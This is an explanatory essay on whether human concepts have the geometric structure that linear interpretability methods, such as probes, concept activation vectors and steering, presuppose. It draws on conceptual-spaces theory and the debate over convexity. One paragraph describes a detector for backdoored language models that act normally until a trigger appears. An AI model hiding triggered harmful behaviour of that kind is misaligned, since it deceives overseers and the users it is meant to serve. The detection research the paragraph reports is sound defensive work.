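# Do human concepts have the geometric structure that linear explanations of AI models presuppose?

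## What it means to map a model's state linearly onto human concepts

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers that encodes what the network has computed about the input so far, but people can't interpret these numbers directly. A linear explanation translates the list into human concepts, such as "striped" or "French", by multiplying the numbers by fixed weights and adding up the results. Much of the research that tries to explain AI systems from their internal workings uses this method, partly because it takes little computation and partly because the same arithmetic can often be used to insert a concept into a network as well as detect one.

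A linear explanation translates a model's internal state into human concepts. Most of the argument over such explanations has been about whether networks store concepts in a form that can be read out with fixed weights. Whether people's concepts have the geometry that a linear map presupposes has had less attention. If they don't, a translation can be accurate in one sense and misleading in another, and it takes some care to distinguish the two.

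### Activations, directions and probes

An activation is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one input. Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, and three specify a point in a room. Several thousand specify a point in a space that nobody can draw, but the same rules of geometry apply. A vector is also a list of numbers, but it helps to picture it as an arrow from one point to another. The way the arrow points, regardless of its length, is its direction. A hyperplane is a flat boundary, which is a line on paper, a plane in a room, and the equivalent in higher dimensions.

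A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict a labelled concept from activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, sums the results and compares the total with a threshold. The points whose total equals the threshold form a hyperplane, and the weights form an arrow at right angles to it. (A map that also adds a constant is technically affine, but most researchers call both kinds "linear".) Researchers keep probes this simple chiefly because a more flexible probe might compute the concept on its own.

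Suppose a layer has only two numbers. Two striped images produce the activations (2, 1) and (3, 2), and two images without stripes produce (0, 1) and (1, 0). One of the simplest probes takes the mean of each group, (2.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and subtracts the second from the first. The difference, (2, 1), is a concept direction for stripes. An image at (x, y) gets the score 2x + y, so the striped images score 5 and 8, and the plain ones score 1 and 2. The point halfway between the two means, (1.5, 1), scores 4, which makes 4 a sensible threshold. A new image at (2, 2) scores 6, so the probe classifies it as striped.

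The same arrow can be used for steering, which means changing a model's activations, usually by adding a vector, to change its output. Adding (2, 1) to the plain image at (1, 0) moves it to (3, 1), where it scores 7. Adding the arrow raises any image's score by 5, the arrow's squared length, but we have to test the network to find out whether it then behaves as if it had been shown stripes.

### Two spaces and a function between them

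Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) set out the assumptions behind this kind of arithmetic in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They describe a model's state by a vector space E_m, whose axes stand for quantities the model handles, such as pixel values or neuron outputs. They write that "[h]umans work in a different vector space", E_h, whose axes stand for an unknown set of concepts that people can understand. An interpretation of the model is then a function g: E_m → E_h, and when g is linear they call this "linear interpretability". They do not require g to be perfect. It may fail to explain parts of E_m, and it will never cover every human concept in E_h.

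The method uses a set of examples to represent each human concept, rather than trying to find E_h. It works as follows.

1. An analyst picks a concept, say stripes, and collects a set of striped photos and a set of random photos. For some of the paper's results 30 photos of each concept sufficed.
2. The analyst runs both sets through the finished network and records the activations f(x) at one chosen layer. The network itself does not change.
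3. The analyst trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector v at right angles to the boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the concept activation vector, or CAV.
4. For each photo of a class such as "zebra", the analyst computes how fast the network's raw zebra score h would rise if the activation moved a tiny step along v. This "conceptual sensitivity" is a directional derivative, S = ∇h(f(x)) · v, with v scaled to length 1.
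5. The TCAV score (for "Testing with CAVs") is the fraction of zebra photos for which S is above zero.
6. Any random pile of photos also yields a vector. To weed out meaningless ones, the analyst repeats the training many times, typically 500, with fresh random photos, and keeps the concept only if a t-test shows that the scores differ reliably from 0.5.

In the two-number example, v is (2, 1) divided by its length, or about (0.89, 0.45). If the zebra score at one photo has the gradient (0.5, −0.2), the sensitivity is about 0.36, and the photo counts because this is positive. A photo with the gradient (−0.3, 0.1) has a sensitivity of about −0.22 and does not count. If 80 of 100 zebra photos count, the TCAV score is 0.8. The score ignores the size of S, so a photo with a barely positive sensitivity counts as much as one with a large positive sensitivity. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean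 that stripes supply 80% of the reason for answering "zebra".

Kim and colleagues tried TCAV on two widely used image classifiers. They found that stripes mattered for zebras, red for fire engines and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Some results suggested bias, such as the high relevance of the "female" concept to the class "apron". They also tested the method on a case where they knew the answer. They put captions on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, trained four networks on versions with different shares of wrong captions, and then removed the captions to see how far each network had relied on the picture. The TCAV scores agreed with the results of this test. For cabs, the picture mattered more than the caption in all four networks. For cucumbers, the picture's score rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did accuracy on uncaptioned photos. Fifty people who looked at saliency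 maps, which highlight influential pixels, identified the more important of the two concepts only 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

TCAV proved useful for examining a model that grades a diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. One type of aneurysm got a high TCAV score at level 1, although doctors associate it with a higher level. The model often mistook level 1 for level 2, and the doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the model to give that type of aneurysm less weight.

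This is decent evidence that a CAV can track what a network relies on, but it is hardly evidence about E_h. Each CAV supplies one row of the function g, so an analyst who stacks 50 CAVs gets a map from activations to 50 numbers. People chose the labels on the axes of the resulting space, but the angles between those axes and the spacing of the points come from the network. Nobody in these experiments measured how people arrange stripes, dots and meshes relative to one another.

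CAVs also have practical problems. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) found that they can be inconsistent between layers, that the vectors for related concepts can be entangled, and that a CAV can depend on where in the image the concept appears. Any of these can lead to a wrong conclusion from TCAV. For example, a high score for one concept may be due to another concept entangled with it. Kim and colleagues had partly anticipated this entanglement and proposed "relative CAVs", which separate a concept from related ones, for example stripes from dots and meshes, instead of from random photos.

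Kim later co-wrote *Position: We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), which starts from the premise that humans and machines have differing concepts. It proposes inventing new words, some for machine concepts that people need to learn and some for human concepts that people want to teach machines. On that view, many of the axes that matter in E_m have no existing counterpart in E_h for g to map them to.

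### What a linear map keeps and what it can lose

A linear map sends a straight line to a straight line or squashes it to a single point. If activation B lies between A and C, then g(B) lies between g(A) and g(C), and a midpoint stays a midpoint. Parallel lines stay parallel unless the map squashes them. A region is convex if it contains every point between any two of its points, and a linear map sends convex regions to convex regions. Conversely, if a human concept fills a convex region of E_h, the activations that g sends there form a convex region of E_m. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposes that natural concepts are convex regions, a theory that would suit linear explanations rather well if it were true.

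A linear map can, however, change lengths and angles. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y, y) slants the page sideways. Before the slant, the two striped images were about 1.41 apart, and so were the two plain ones. Afterwards, the striped images are at (3, 1) and (5, 2), which are 2.24 apart, while the plain ones are at (1, 1) and (1, 0), exactly 1 apart. The map loses no information, since subtracting y from the first coordinate undoes it. Yet anyone who measures dissimilarity by distance would now conclude that the striped images differ from each other more than twice as much as the plain ones do.

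Before the slant, the arrow (2, 1) served both as the weights of a probe and as a steering vector. After the slant, the probe needs the weights (2, −1) to give every image its old score, while the steering vector becomes (3, 1). The two arrows now point 45 degrees apart. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, make the general point that probes and steering vectors transform by different rules, and that identifying one with the other requires an inner product, a rule for computing lengths and angles. They give an example from research on why chatbots refuse requests. Arditi and others computed one vector and used it in two ways, once by adding it at full length to the activations, and once by scaling it to length 1 and removing the activations' component along it. Both operations worked, and both are legitimate, but the phrase "a single refusal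 direction" refers to two mathematical objects.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows that a network's own coordinates do little to establish which angles between concepts are meaningful, at least at the last layer of a language model. There the model scores each possible next word by taking the inner product of a vector for the context and a vector for the word. One can apply an invertible linear transformation that changes the angles between context vectors, and a compensating transformation to the word vectors, without changing any output probability. Because training depends on the vectors only through those probabilities, it gives no reason to expect ordinary angles between concept vectors to mean anything.

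### Five assumptions about human concepts

Calling E_h a vector space sounds like a harmless convenience. In practice the phrase can bring in at least five assumptions about how people's concepts work, and they are quite different from one another:

1. Judged dissimilarity is a distance. If people find a wolf more like a dog than like a goldfish, the points for the three should lie accordingly, and the judgements should follow the rules of distance (A is as far from B as B is from A, for instance).
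2. A concept is one side of a flat boundary, with all the striped things on one side and everything else on the other.
3. Membership rises steadily along a direction. Going further along the stripe direction makes a thing more striped and never less.
4. The direction is the same in every context. Whatever turns a plain shirt into a striped shirt also turns a plain wall into a striped wall.
5. Concepts combine by addition. The vector for "red" plus the vector for "striped" gives the vector for something red and striped.

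In mathematics, a vector space is a set of things that can be added together and scaled. The term therefore implies addition, and it also implies sameness across contexts, because an arrow in a vector space is the same arrow wherever it starts. It does not imply distance. Yao and colleagues note that none of the usual formulations of linear representation needs an inner product, but the evidence for them often does, most commonly because it uses cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors, as a measure of how alike they are). Kim and colleagues also relied on angles when they sorted pictures by their cosine similarity to a CAV. With a CAV for "CEO", the top three pictures of stripes were pinstripes.

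The flat boundary and the steady rise concern where a concept lies in the space, and a vector space requires neither. Suppose a network's activations map linearly and perfectly onto temperature as people feel it. Lukewarm things lie between two cut-offs, with cold below and hot above, so no single threshold picks them out. Moving steadily from cold to hot makes a thing first more lukewarm and then less. The linear explanation would still be right about temperature, but it would be a mistake to give "lukewarm" a direction of its own.

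Researchers formalise addition more often than the other assumptions, but for networks rather than people. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives each concept a vector and sets the network's hidden state equal to the sum of those vectors. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe a weighted sum, which lets a concept be present to a greater or lesser degree. A plain sum is limited as a model of human thought because it gives the same total for "a red square and a blue circle" and "a blue square and a red circle", which contain the same four concepts but which people don't confuse.

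### Detection, grading and structure

How much geometric structure a linear explanation requires of human concepts depends on the claim it is used to make. A detection claim is that a concept is present, for example that an image contains stripes. A grading claim is that the explanation measures how far the concept applies, so that a higher score means a more striped image. A structure claim is that the mapping preserves relations among human concepts, so that concepts people find similar have nearby vectors, or an analogy among words becomes a parallelogram among their vectors.

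A probe that only detects a concept needs people to label examples, but it doesn't need human concepts to form a vector space. In the worked example, somebody only had to sort four images into two piles. The probe will work as long as people agree on the labels and the network puts the two groups of images on opposite sides of a hyperplane, even if the human concept has no geometry. In that case, the flat boundary is a property of the network's space and shouldn't be attributed to the human mind.

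A claim about grading needs more evidence. The striped image at (3, 2) scores 8 and the one at (2, 1) scores 5, but this doesn't show that the first is more striped, because the probe was built from labels that were only "striped" or "not striped". The score measures how far an activation lies from the boundary, which can be large for reasons unrelated to how striped a person would call the image. Supporting a grading claim requires collecting graded judgements from people and comparing them with the scores. Supporting a structure claim requires measuring relations between concepts on the human side as well, and E_h must then be taken literally.

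| Assumption about human concepts | Detection | Grading | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissimilarity is a distance | No | No | Yes, if the claim concerns similarity |
| Flat boundary | No; the activations need one | Only for a cut-off between members and non-members | No; concepts may have other shapes |
| Steady rise along a direction | No | Yes | Only for comparisons of degree |
| Same direction in every context | No; one boundary that works in all of them will do | Yes, for comparisons across contexts | Yes |
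| Combination by addition | No | No | Yes, for analogies and compound concepts |

In the worked example, the probe separates all four images without error, but no single change corresponds to adding stripes. If (2, 1) is the image at (0, 1) with stripes painted on, and (3, 2) is the image at (1, 0) with stripes painted on, then painting stripes moves one image by (2, 0) and the other by (2, 2), which are 45 degrees apart. If the images are paired the other way round, the moves are (3, 1) and (1, 1), which are not parallel either.

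Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) make similar distinctions for networks in *Do vision models know that three is three?* Linear separability means that a hyperplane divides the classes. Directional linearity means that changing the concept always moves the activation in the same direction, though the distance can vary. Additive linearity means that the distance is also the same. They tested directional linearity in 46 vision models, asking, for example, whether the change from two to three has the same direction for handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and spheres. Within one kind of image, models had a direction for this change that beat chance in every case. Between kinds, the direction carried over better than chance in only 46.9% of cases. For the change from dry to wet, the figures were 97.8% within one kind of image and 18.3% between kinds.

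A person sees the same number in three fingers and in the digit 3, but many of these models have no shared direction for it. Models whose directions were more consistent within each kind of image also tended to have directions that held across kinds, so this fragmentation may shrink as models improve. For now, it is a good reason to distrust a concept direction on data unlike the data that produced it.

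### Versions of the linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted five papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2022, and 612 by December 2025. A large share of these papers cite the hypothesis as a reason for using a linear tool, without testing it.

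The linear representation hypothesis has a strong and a weak form, a distinction that Lee and colleagues credit to a 2024 essay by Smith. The strong form holds that all the features a network uses are linear directions, and the weak form holds that some are. The strong form looks false, since researchers have found features with other shapes, such as days of the week that lie on a circle. Plenty of examples support the weak form, but almost nothing could count against it, because a defender can always reply that a nonlinear feature was not one of the "some". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. That seems about right, although the approximation is useful only to someone who knows which settings those are.

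"Linear" can also mean different things. In a talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch (2023) called the linear representation hypothesis folk wisdom and described giving up on whether it was true in order to find out what it meant. Park, Choe and Veitch distinguish three readings, which have no obvious connection to one another. On the subspace reading, the arrow from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the arrow from "man" to "woman". On the measurement reading, a linear probe can predict the concept, such as whether the next word will be French. On the intervention reading, adding a vector changes one concept and leaves others alone, so that, for example, the output switches from English to French but still concerns a woman.

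Park and colleagues prove that different notions of linear representation are connected under certain conditions. One link follows from how a language model predicts words. The model computes a vector λ for the context, has a vector γ for each word, and gives each word a probability proportional to exp(λ · γ). The log of the ratio between the probabilities of "queen" and "king" is therefore λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)), because everything else cancels. So if all such female-minus-male differences point the same way, that common direction is already a linear probe for whether the next word will be female.

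Intervening on gender requires a steering vector in the space of contexts. Its product with the female-minus-male direction must be positive, and its product with the direction of every concept that can vary independently of gender, such as language, must be zero. Adding it to the context then raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "roi" over "king". In ordinary geometry, the steering vector and the probe generally point in different directions. Park and colleagues define a "causal inner product", under which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles, and prove that it makes the two directions coincide. In experiments on the language model LLaMA-2, they found directions for gender, translation between languages and the link from country to capital, among others.

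People have cited this elegant result for more than it shows. Lee and colleagues point out that it covers only the last layer, while experimenters usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. They also report a later objection that the near-perpendicular concept directions found in experiments are weaker evidence than they look, because even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

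The definition of a concept matters more on the human side of the mapping. Park and colleagues take a concept to be any factor that one can change in isolation, and their formal results concern two-way contrasts such as male and female. Many human concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite. Park, Choe and colleagues extend the theory to such cases in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. A feature like "is an animal" becomes a vector with a meaningful length, and a category with several members becomes a polytope, a flat-sided solid. They estimated representations for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a dictionary database that arranges words in a hierarchy. This compares the model's structure with a human-made one, which is rarer than one would hope, though a hierarchy compiled by lexicographers is not a measurement of how people think.

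Lee and colleagues conclude from all these versions that "Is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not a well-defined question. A claim that evidence could refute has to name a model, a layer, a feature and a set of data, and examples in their survey show why each of these matters. GloVe, an early set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one. A small network trained on records of the board game Othello seemed at first to lack a linear code for the board, since probes for "black stone" and "white stone" reached only 62% to 75% accuracy. When researchers redefined the feature as "my stone" and "your stone", the probes reached 99% at the fourth layer, which showed that the network did have a linear code for the board.

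In their definition, a model represents a feature linearly if there are weights W and a constant b for which W · activation + b predicts the feature's label with an average error below a stated tolerance on the chosen data. The label may be a category, a number or a vector, and these options correspond closely to detection, grading and structure claims. People must be able to sort inputs to supply categories and rate them to supply numbers. Only a vector label requires a human vector space, and researchers who use one must explain where its coordinates came from. The definition also assumes that each input has one correct label. If people would call the same thing tall in one setting and short in another, the data must specify the setting for the label to be meaningful.

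### Decoding and use

Lee and colleagues also want anyone making a testable claim to specify whether it is about information that can be decoded from the activations or information that the model uses. A successful probe shows that the information can be decoded, but not that the model uses it, because later layers may never use what the probe found. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can also do well by memorising individual words. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, the original probe's success is weak evidence about the concept.

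Testing whether the network uses the probe's direction requires an intervention. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and others introduced, the researcher deletes the part of each activation that lies along that direction and checks how the model's performance changes. In the two-number example, this moves the image at (2, 2) to (−0.4, 0.8), where its stripe score is 0. Every other image also scores 0, so the probe can no longer tell them apart. If the network now gets worse at recognising zebras, it was probably using that direction.

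The inference is less reliable than it sounds. Barez and colleagues warn that the deletion may leave traces of the concept or damage other concepts. Unchanged performance doesn't show that the network wasn't using the information either, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere or reach the same answer another way. TCAV falls somewhere in between. It bears on use because it measures how the output responds to a change along the concept direction, but that change is infinitesimal, and the result depends on how well the CAV isolates the concept.

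Some purposes don't require evidence that the model uses the direction. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and others built for language models with a planted backdoor, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The detector is a difference of means, as in the worked example, between prompts in which the model answers yes and prompts in which it answers no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. Neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appears in these prompts. In tests, prompts with the trigger outscored prompts without it more than 99 times in 100. Barez and colleagues relay the explanation that triggered and untriggered activations lie so far apart that many directions would separate them. This hardly matters if the detector is used only as an alarm, but it matters a great deal for the claim that the direction means "dangerous"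 in the ordinary sense of the word.

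## Concepts as convex regions of a similarity space

A direction in a network can match what people ordinarily mean by "dangerous" only if that meaning has some structure of its own. The best-known geometric account of that structure is Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces. He treats a concept as a region in a space where distance stands for dissimilarity. He predicts that the region is convex, so anything that lies between two dogs in the space is also a dog.

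In *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning*, Gärdenfors (2024) wants to explain, among other things, how children learn words so fast. He points out that a teenager who finishes high school understanding 50,000 to 60,000 words has learned nine or ten a day, often from a single example. That would be hopeless if a word could mean any collection of things, but a few examples can narrow down a word's meaning considerably if words mean compact regions of a space.

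### Dimensions, domains and regions

The axes of a conceptual space are "quality dimensions", ways things can differ, such as height, temperature or pitch. Psychologists call dimensions integral when people can't perceive one without the others. For example, nobody can see the hue of a red patch without also seeing how bright it is. Dimensions that people can judge one at a time are separable. A domain is a set of integral dimensions that are separable from all others. Colour is a domain with three dimensions: hue, saturation (how vivid the colour is) and brightness. Temperature is a domain with only one.

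Gärdenfors defines a property as a convex region of a single domain and holds that basic adjectives express properties. He therefore predicts that no language has a single word for "green or orange", because those colours lie in separate parts of colour space, or an adjective that means "long and hot", because it would span two domains. "Ripe" seems to conflict with the second prediction, since a ripe fruit differs from an unripe one in colour, taste and texture.

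Gärdenfors reserves the word "concept" for something that spans several domains, as the meanings of most nouns do. The concept "dog" has a convex region in each of many domains, including shape, size, sound, smell, colour and texture. It also includes a weight for each domain, called its salience, because a dog's shape matters more than its smell when people judge similarity. These weights shift with context. "Roe" and "caviar" both denote fish eggs, but biology has more weight in "roe" and food has more weight in "caviar". Finally, a concept includes the correlations between its domains. In fruit, for example, ripeness, colour and taste vary together.

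### Building a space from similarity ratings

Researchers can't measure the position of a concept directly, so they usually infer it from judgements of similarity. The standard technique is multidimensional scaling. People rate how dissimilar each pair of items is, and a computer looks for an arrangement of points whose distances match the ratings as closely as possible.

Suppose people rate the dissimilarity between a dog and a wolf at 2, and between a goldfish and either of them at 5. No arrangement on a line fits these ratings. The best one, by squared error, puts the dog at 0, the wolf at 1.33 and the goldfish at 5.67, which gets every distance wrong by 0.67. An arrangement on a plane fits perfectly, with the dog at (−1, 0), the wolf at (1, 0) and the goldfish at about (0, 4.9). An analyst starts with one dimension and adds more, one at a time, until another hardly improves the fit. The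 method assumes that the ratings behave roughly like distances, which they don't always do.

The resulting axes are arbitrary if the distance is Euclidean (straight-line), because rotating the whole arrangement leaves every distance the same. The ratings therefore can't determine which direction corresponds to "size" or "fierceness", and the analyst has to decide by looking at the picture. This makes such a space quite different from E_h as Kim and colleagues described it, where each axis is already a human concept.

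Douven, Verheyen and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based reasoning in conceptual spaces*, had students drag the names of 20 mammals around a screen until similar animals sat close together, which spared each student from rating all 190 pairs. The students then rated, out of 100, the strength of inferences such as "cats have property M4, so zebras have it too". For most of the 58 students in the analysis, the distance between two animals on the screen predicted how strong the inference seemed. If the screen is one unit across, the average student's rating was about 80 × exp(−2.65d) for animals a distance d apart, which gives 61 at a distance of 0.1 and 21 at a distance of 0.5.

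This is good evidence that distances in a similarity space reflect something about how people think, and not just how they arrange names. But each student had a different space, and the flat screen limited every space to two dimensions. The study also didn't test convexity, and it left out the prototype of the category "mammal", partly because psychologists doubt that there is one.

### Why nearest prototypes give convex regions

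Gärdenfors's usual route from similarity to convexity goes through prototypes. Suppose someone remembers a typical dog, at the point p, and a typical fox, at the point q, and names each new animal after whichever is nearer. With Euclidean distance, an animal at x counts as a dog if

|x − p|² < |x − q|².

Multiplying out both sides gives

|x|² − 2x·p + |p|² < |x|² − 2x·q + |q|².

The term |x|² cancels, which leaves

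2x·(p − q) > |p|² − |q|².

This compares a weighted sum of the coordinates of x with a threshold, so the boundary is flat and the dogs occupy a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a hyperplane. If there are also wolves and jackals, a dog has to be nearer to p than to any other prototype, so the dog region is the overlap of several half-spaces. An overlap of convex regions is convex, because a point between two members of the overlap belongs to every region. Mathematicians call the resulting division of the space a Voronoi tessellation.

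The inequality also describes the probe for stripes in the earlier worked example. The two group means there were (2.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and substituting them for p and q gives 2x + y > 4, which is the probe's direction and threshold. Gärdenfors suggests that people form a prototype by averaging the examples they have met. His model of a learner choosing between two categories therefore uses the same arithmetic as the simplest kind of linear probe, but applies it to a different space.

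### How unequal weights bend the boundary

The cancellation works only if both distances count equally. Hernández-Conde's *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* suggests they may not. Someone who has met hundreds of dogs but hardly any foxes might be more likely to call an ambiguous animal a dog, as if its distance from the typical dog counted for less.

Put the typical fox at (0, 0) and the typical dog at (3, 0), and count distance to the dog at half. The boundary is where

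√(x² + y²) = ½√((x − 3)² + y²).

Squaring both sides and multiplying by 4 gives 4x² + 4y² = x² − 6x + 9 + y². This simplifies to x² + y² + 2x = 3, or

(x + 1)² + y² = 4.

The boundary is a circle centred at (−1, 0) with radius 2, with foxes inside and dogs outside. The fox region is convex, but the dog region is not, because it has a hole in it. An animal at (−4, 0) is 4 from the perfect fox and 7 from the perfect dog, but the 7 counts as 3.5, so the animal is a dog. An animal at (4, 0) is also a dog, yet the point halfway between them, (0, 0), is the perfect fox.

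It is strange to call the animal at (−4, 0) a dog, since it differs from dogs in the same way a fox does, but to a greater degree. That may be a better reason to doubt the weighting rule than to doubt convexity. Gärdenfors accepted the mathematics but replied that he knew of no psychological data supporting the rule.

Gärdenfors's salience weights could also make the regions non-convex. If shape counts double for every category, this only stretches one axis, so the squared terms still cancel and the regions stay convex. But Gärdenfors gives each category its own weights. If people weigh shape heavily when they compare an animal with the typical dog, and colour heavily when they compare it with the typical fox, the squared terms no longer cancel and the boundary curves. The regions are reliably convex only if people use the same weights for all the categories they are choosing between.

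Changing the type of distance can also break convexity. For separable dimensions, psychologists often use city-block distance, which adds up the differences along each axis. With prototypes at (0, 0) and (2, 1), the point (0.4, 3) is 3.4 from the first and 3.6 from the second, and (1.4, 0) is 1.4 from the first and 1.6 from the second, so both belong with (0, 0). The point halfway between them, (0.9, 1.5), is 2.4 from (0, 0) and 1.6 from (2, 1), so it belongs to the other category.

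### The evidence from colour words

Convexity describes colour categories very well. The main data come from the survey described in Kay and Cook's *World Color Survey*, which recorded how people name colours in 110 unwritten languages, with an average of 24 speakers of each. Jäger used these data to test Gärdenfors's prediction in *Natural color categories are convex sets* (2009), and again in a fuller version the next year. He first simplified the naming data using principal component analysis, a method that finds the main patterns in a large table of data. He then placed the colour categories in CIELab, a three-dimensional space designed so that distances reflect how different two colours look to people. The categories were convex in all the languages, apart from negligible deviations.

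The result is hard to explain by speakers having learned their colours from the same books, because the survey covered unwritten languages from around the world. But Jäger simplified the data before testing them, so the finding concerns the regular patterns in colour naming rather than every individual answer.

There is much less evidence outside colour. Douven built a space of vessel shapes and asked people which vessels were bowls and which were vases. For each person, he drew the smallest convex region containing everything that person had called a bowl, and checked whether it also contained anything the person had not called a bowl. With few exceptions it didn't, and the same was true of vases. The test is useful because "bowl" is a noun and a convex region could easily have failed to fit it. But the test covers only shape, which is just part of what makes something a bowl.

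### Whether convexity has to hold

Hernández-Conde argues that nothing in the case for convexity forces us to accept it, though he doesn't claim to have shown that human concepts aren't convex. Prototype theory, for example, supports only the weaker condition that concepts are star-shaped. A region is star-shaped if it has a centre from which a straight line to any member stays inside the region. Suppose P is the nearest prototype to an object O, and A lies on the line between them. If another prototype Q were nearer to A than P is, going from O through A to Q would be shorter than going from O to P. Q would then be nearer to O than P is, which contradicts the assumption. So A belongs with P, and the region is star-shaped around P. This also holds for city-block distance, but not for the weighted distances in the fox example, where the line from (−4, 0) to the typical dog passes through the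 typical fox.

He also objects to an argument for convexity based on communication. Jäger modelled a game in which a speaker sees, say, a shade of red and utters a word, and a listener guesses the shade. Both do better the closer the guess is. After many rounds, the players settle on words that divide the space by nearest prototype. Hernández-Conde calls it circular to cite this model in favour of convexity, because it assumes Euclidean distance. His objection seems only half right, since the model does explain why people might divide a space by nearest prototype. But it can't show that the resulting regions are convex without separate evidence that the distance is Euclidean.

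That evidence is mixed. Euclidean and city-block distance belong to a family of distances calculated by raising the difference along each axis to a power, adding the results, and taking the matching root of the sum. The power is 1 for city-block distance and 2 for Euclidean distance. Psychologists have found that a power of 2 fits integral dimensions better than a power of 1, but Hernández-Conde cites an experiment by Handel and Imai in which 1.7 fit best. At that value, nearest-prototype regions can be slightly non-convex. For practical purposes such as building a probe, this slight non-convexity may not matter much.

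In *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*, Gärdenfors agrees that prototype theory alone supports only star-shaped regions, and that other kinds of distance can produce non-convex ones. But he says he always meant convexity as an empirical prediction, not a necessary truth, and that it would have no content if it were guaranteed to hold. He also doesn't tie convexity to prototypes. He points out that "long" and "heavy" pick out convex regions even though there is no prototypical length or weight.

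The two also disagree about particular cases. Hernández-Conde notes that apples have a dent, so their shape isn't convex. Gärdenfors answers that convexity applies to the set of apple shapes, so any shape between those of two apples should also be an apple shape. He is surely right, though he admits that nobody can test the claim directly until someone specifies the dimensions of the shape space.

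Swans are a harder case for convexity. Hernández-Conde says that their colours form two separate regions, white and black, with grey between them in colour space. Gärdenfors replies that colour isn't part of what makes something a swan. If explorers found a yellow bird that was like a swan in every other way, they would call it a swan, much as Europeans did when they met black swans in Australia. This reply is plausible for swans but risky as a general strategy, because a defender who can choose a concept's domains afterwards can drop any domain in which convexity fails. To keep the prediction testable, researchers would need to fix the relevant domains before looking at the regions.

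### From single domains to whole concepts

Most of the support for convexity, both mathematical and empirical, concerns concepts within a single domain, such as colours. "Dog" and "car" are more typical of everyday concepts. Children learn many such nouns before they learn colour words, and the nouns carry more information. If you know that something is snow, you can infer its temperature, texture and colour, whereas knowing that it is white gives you only its colour.

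When a concept covers several domains, correlations between them matter. The concept "child", for example, covers age and height. In Gärdenfors's theory, it has a range of ages and a range of heights, which together form a rectangle that includes babies as tall as teenagers. A slanted band would reflect that older children are taller, and it is convex if "between" means "on the straight line between". But age and height are separable, which suggests city-block distance. Under that distance, a point is between two others if it lies on any shortest route along the grid from one to the other, and the only convex regions with any width and height are rectangles with sides parallel to the axes. So whether "child" is convex depends on the choice of geometry, which similarity ratings for colours can't settle.

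Nelson Goodman's made-up word "grue" illustrates a related problem with the choice of dimensions. A thing is grue if people examine it before some future date and find it green, or if it is blue and they do not examine it before then. If we add a time axis to colour space, green is convex, but grue is not, because it switches from green to blue at the chosen date. Gärdenfors takes this as a sign that convexity separates natural concepts from contrived ones. But someone who started with grue-like dimensions could make grue convex and green non-convex.

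Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, argue that Gärdenfors's criteria pick out the few concepts that suit creatures with limited minds, a property they call "cognitive sparseness". They don't think this makes the concepts natural, because the geometry doesn't guarantee that the concepts correspond to divisions in the world. For example, the criteria can't be used to distinguish a natural kind from a fictional one. Scholz and Vosgerau propose that natural concepts are those that people discover by interacting with the real world.

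Convexity in a human similarity space matters for interpreting a network even if it reveals nothing about the world, because the aim is to describe the network in concepts people have. But the criticism still removes one reason to expect networks to share those concepts. Any good learner might find the boundary around dogs if they formed a natural cluster in the world, but if that boundary depends more on the limits of human memory, a network with different limits could have a different boundary.

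### One region, several directions

If the theory is right, a network could in principle hold a stretched or slanted copy of a human conceptual space. The regions would still be convex, and an analyst could recover the original space with fixed weights. Nearest-prototype categories are also easy to compute linearly, because the nearest prototype p to a point x is the one with the highest value of x·p − |p|²/2. Each category therefore needs one set of weights, one constant and a comparison with the other categories.

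The claim that a concept is a convex region differs from the claim that it is a direction. A single direction with a threshold defines a half-space, which is unbounded. A bounded region is the intersection of at least three half-spaces on a plane, four in three dimensions, and one more for each further dimension. A region with a curved boundary needs infinitely many. A single direction suits a concept like "long", which has no upper limit, but most concepts of colours, shapes and animals are bounded on every side.

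The score doesn't measure typicality either. If the prototype of striped images is at (2.5, 1.5), an image there scores 6.5 on the stripe probe, while one at (25, 15) scores 65, although it is about 26 units from the prototype. If people judge how good an example is by its closeness to a prototype, the second image is a worse example despite its higher score.

Hue is a further complication because it forms a circle. Moving from red through orange, yellow, green, blue and purple leads back to red, so a colour can't keep increasing in hue indefinitely. Placing the circle on a plane takes two coordinates, with grey at the centre and the most vivid colours around the rim. "Orange" is then a wedge between two lines that meet at grey, and defining it takes two half-planes. A category that covered exactly half the circle would need only one. A linear map can still project a network's activations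 onto this plane, but it can't represent hue as a single direction without putting colours from opposite sides of the circle at the same point.

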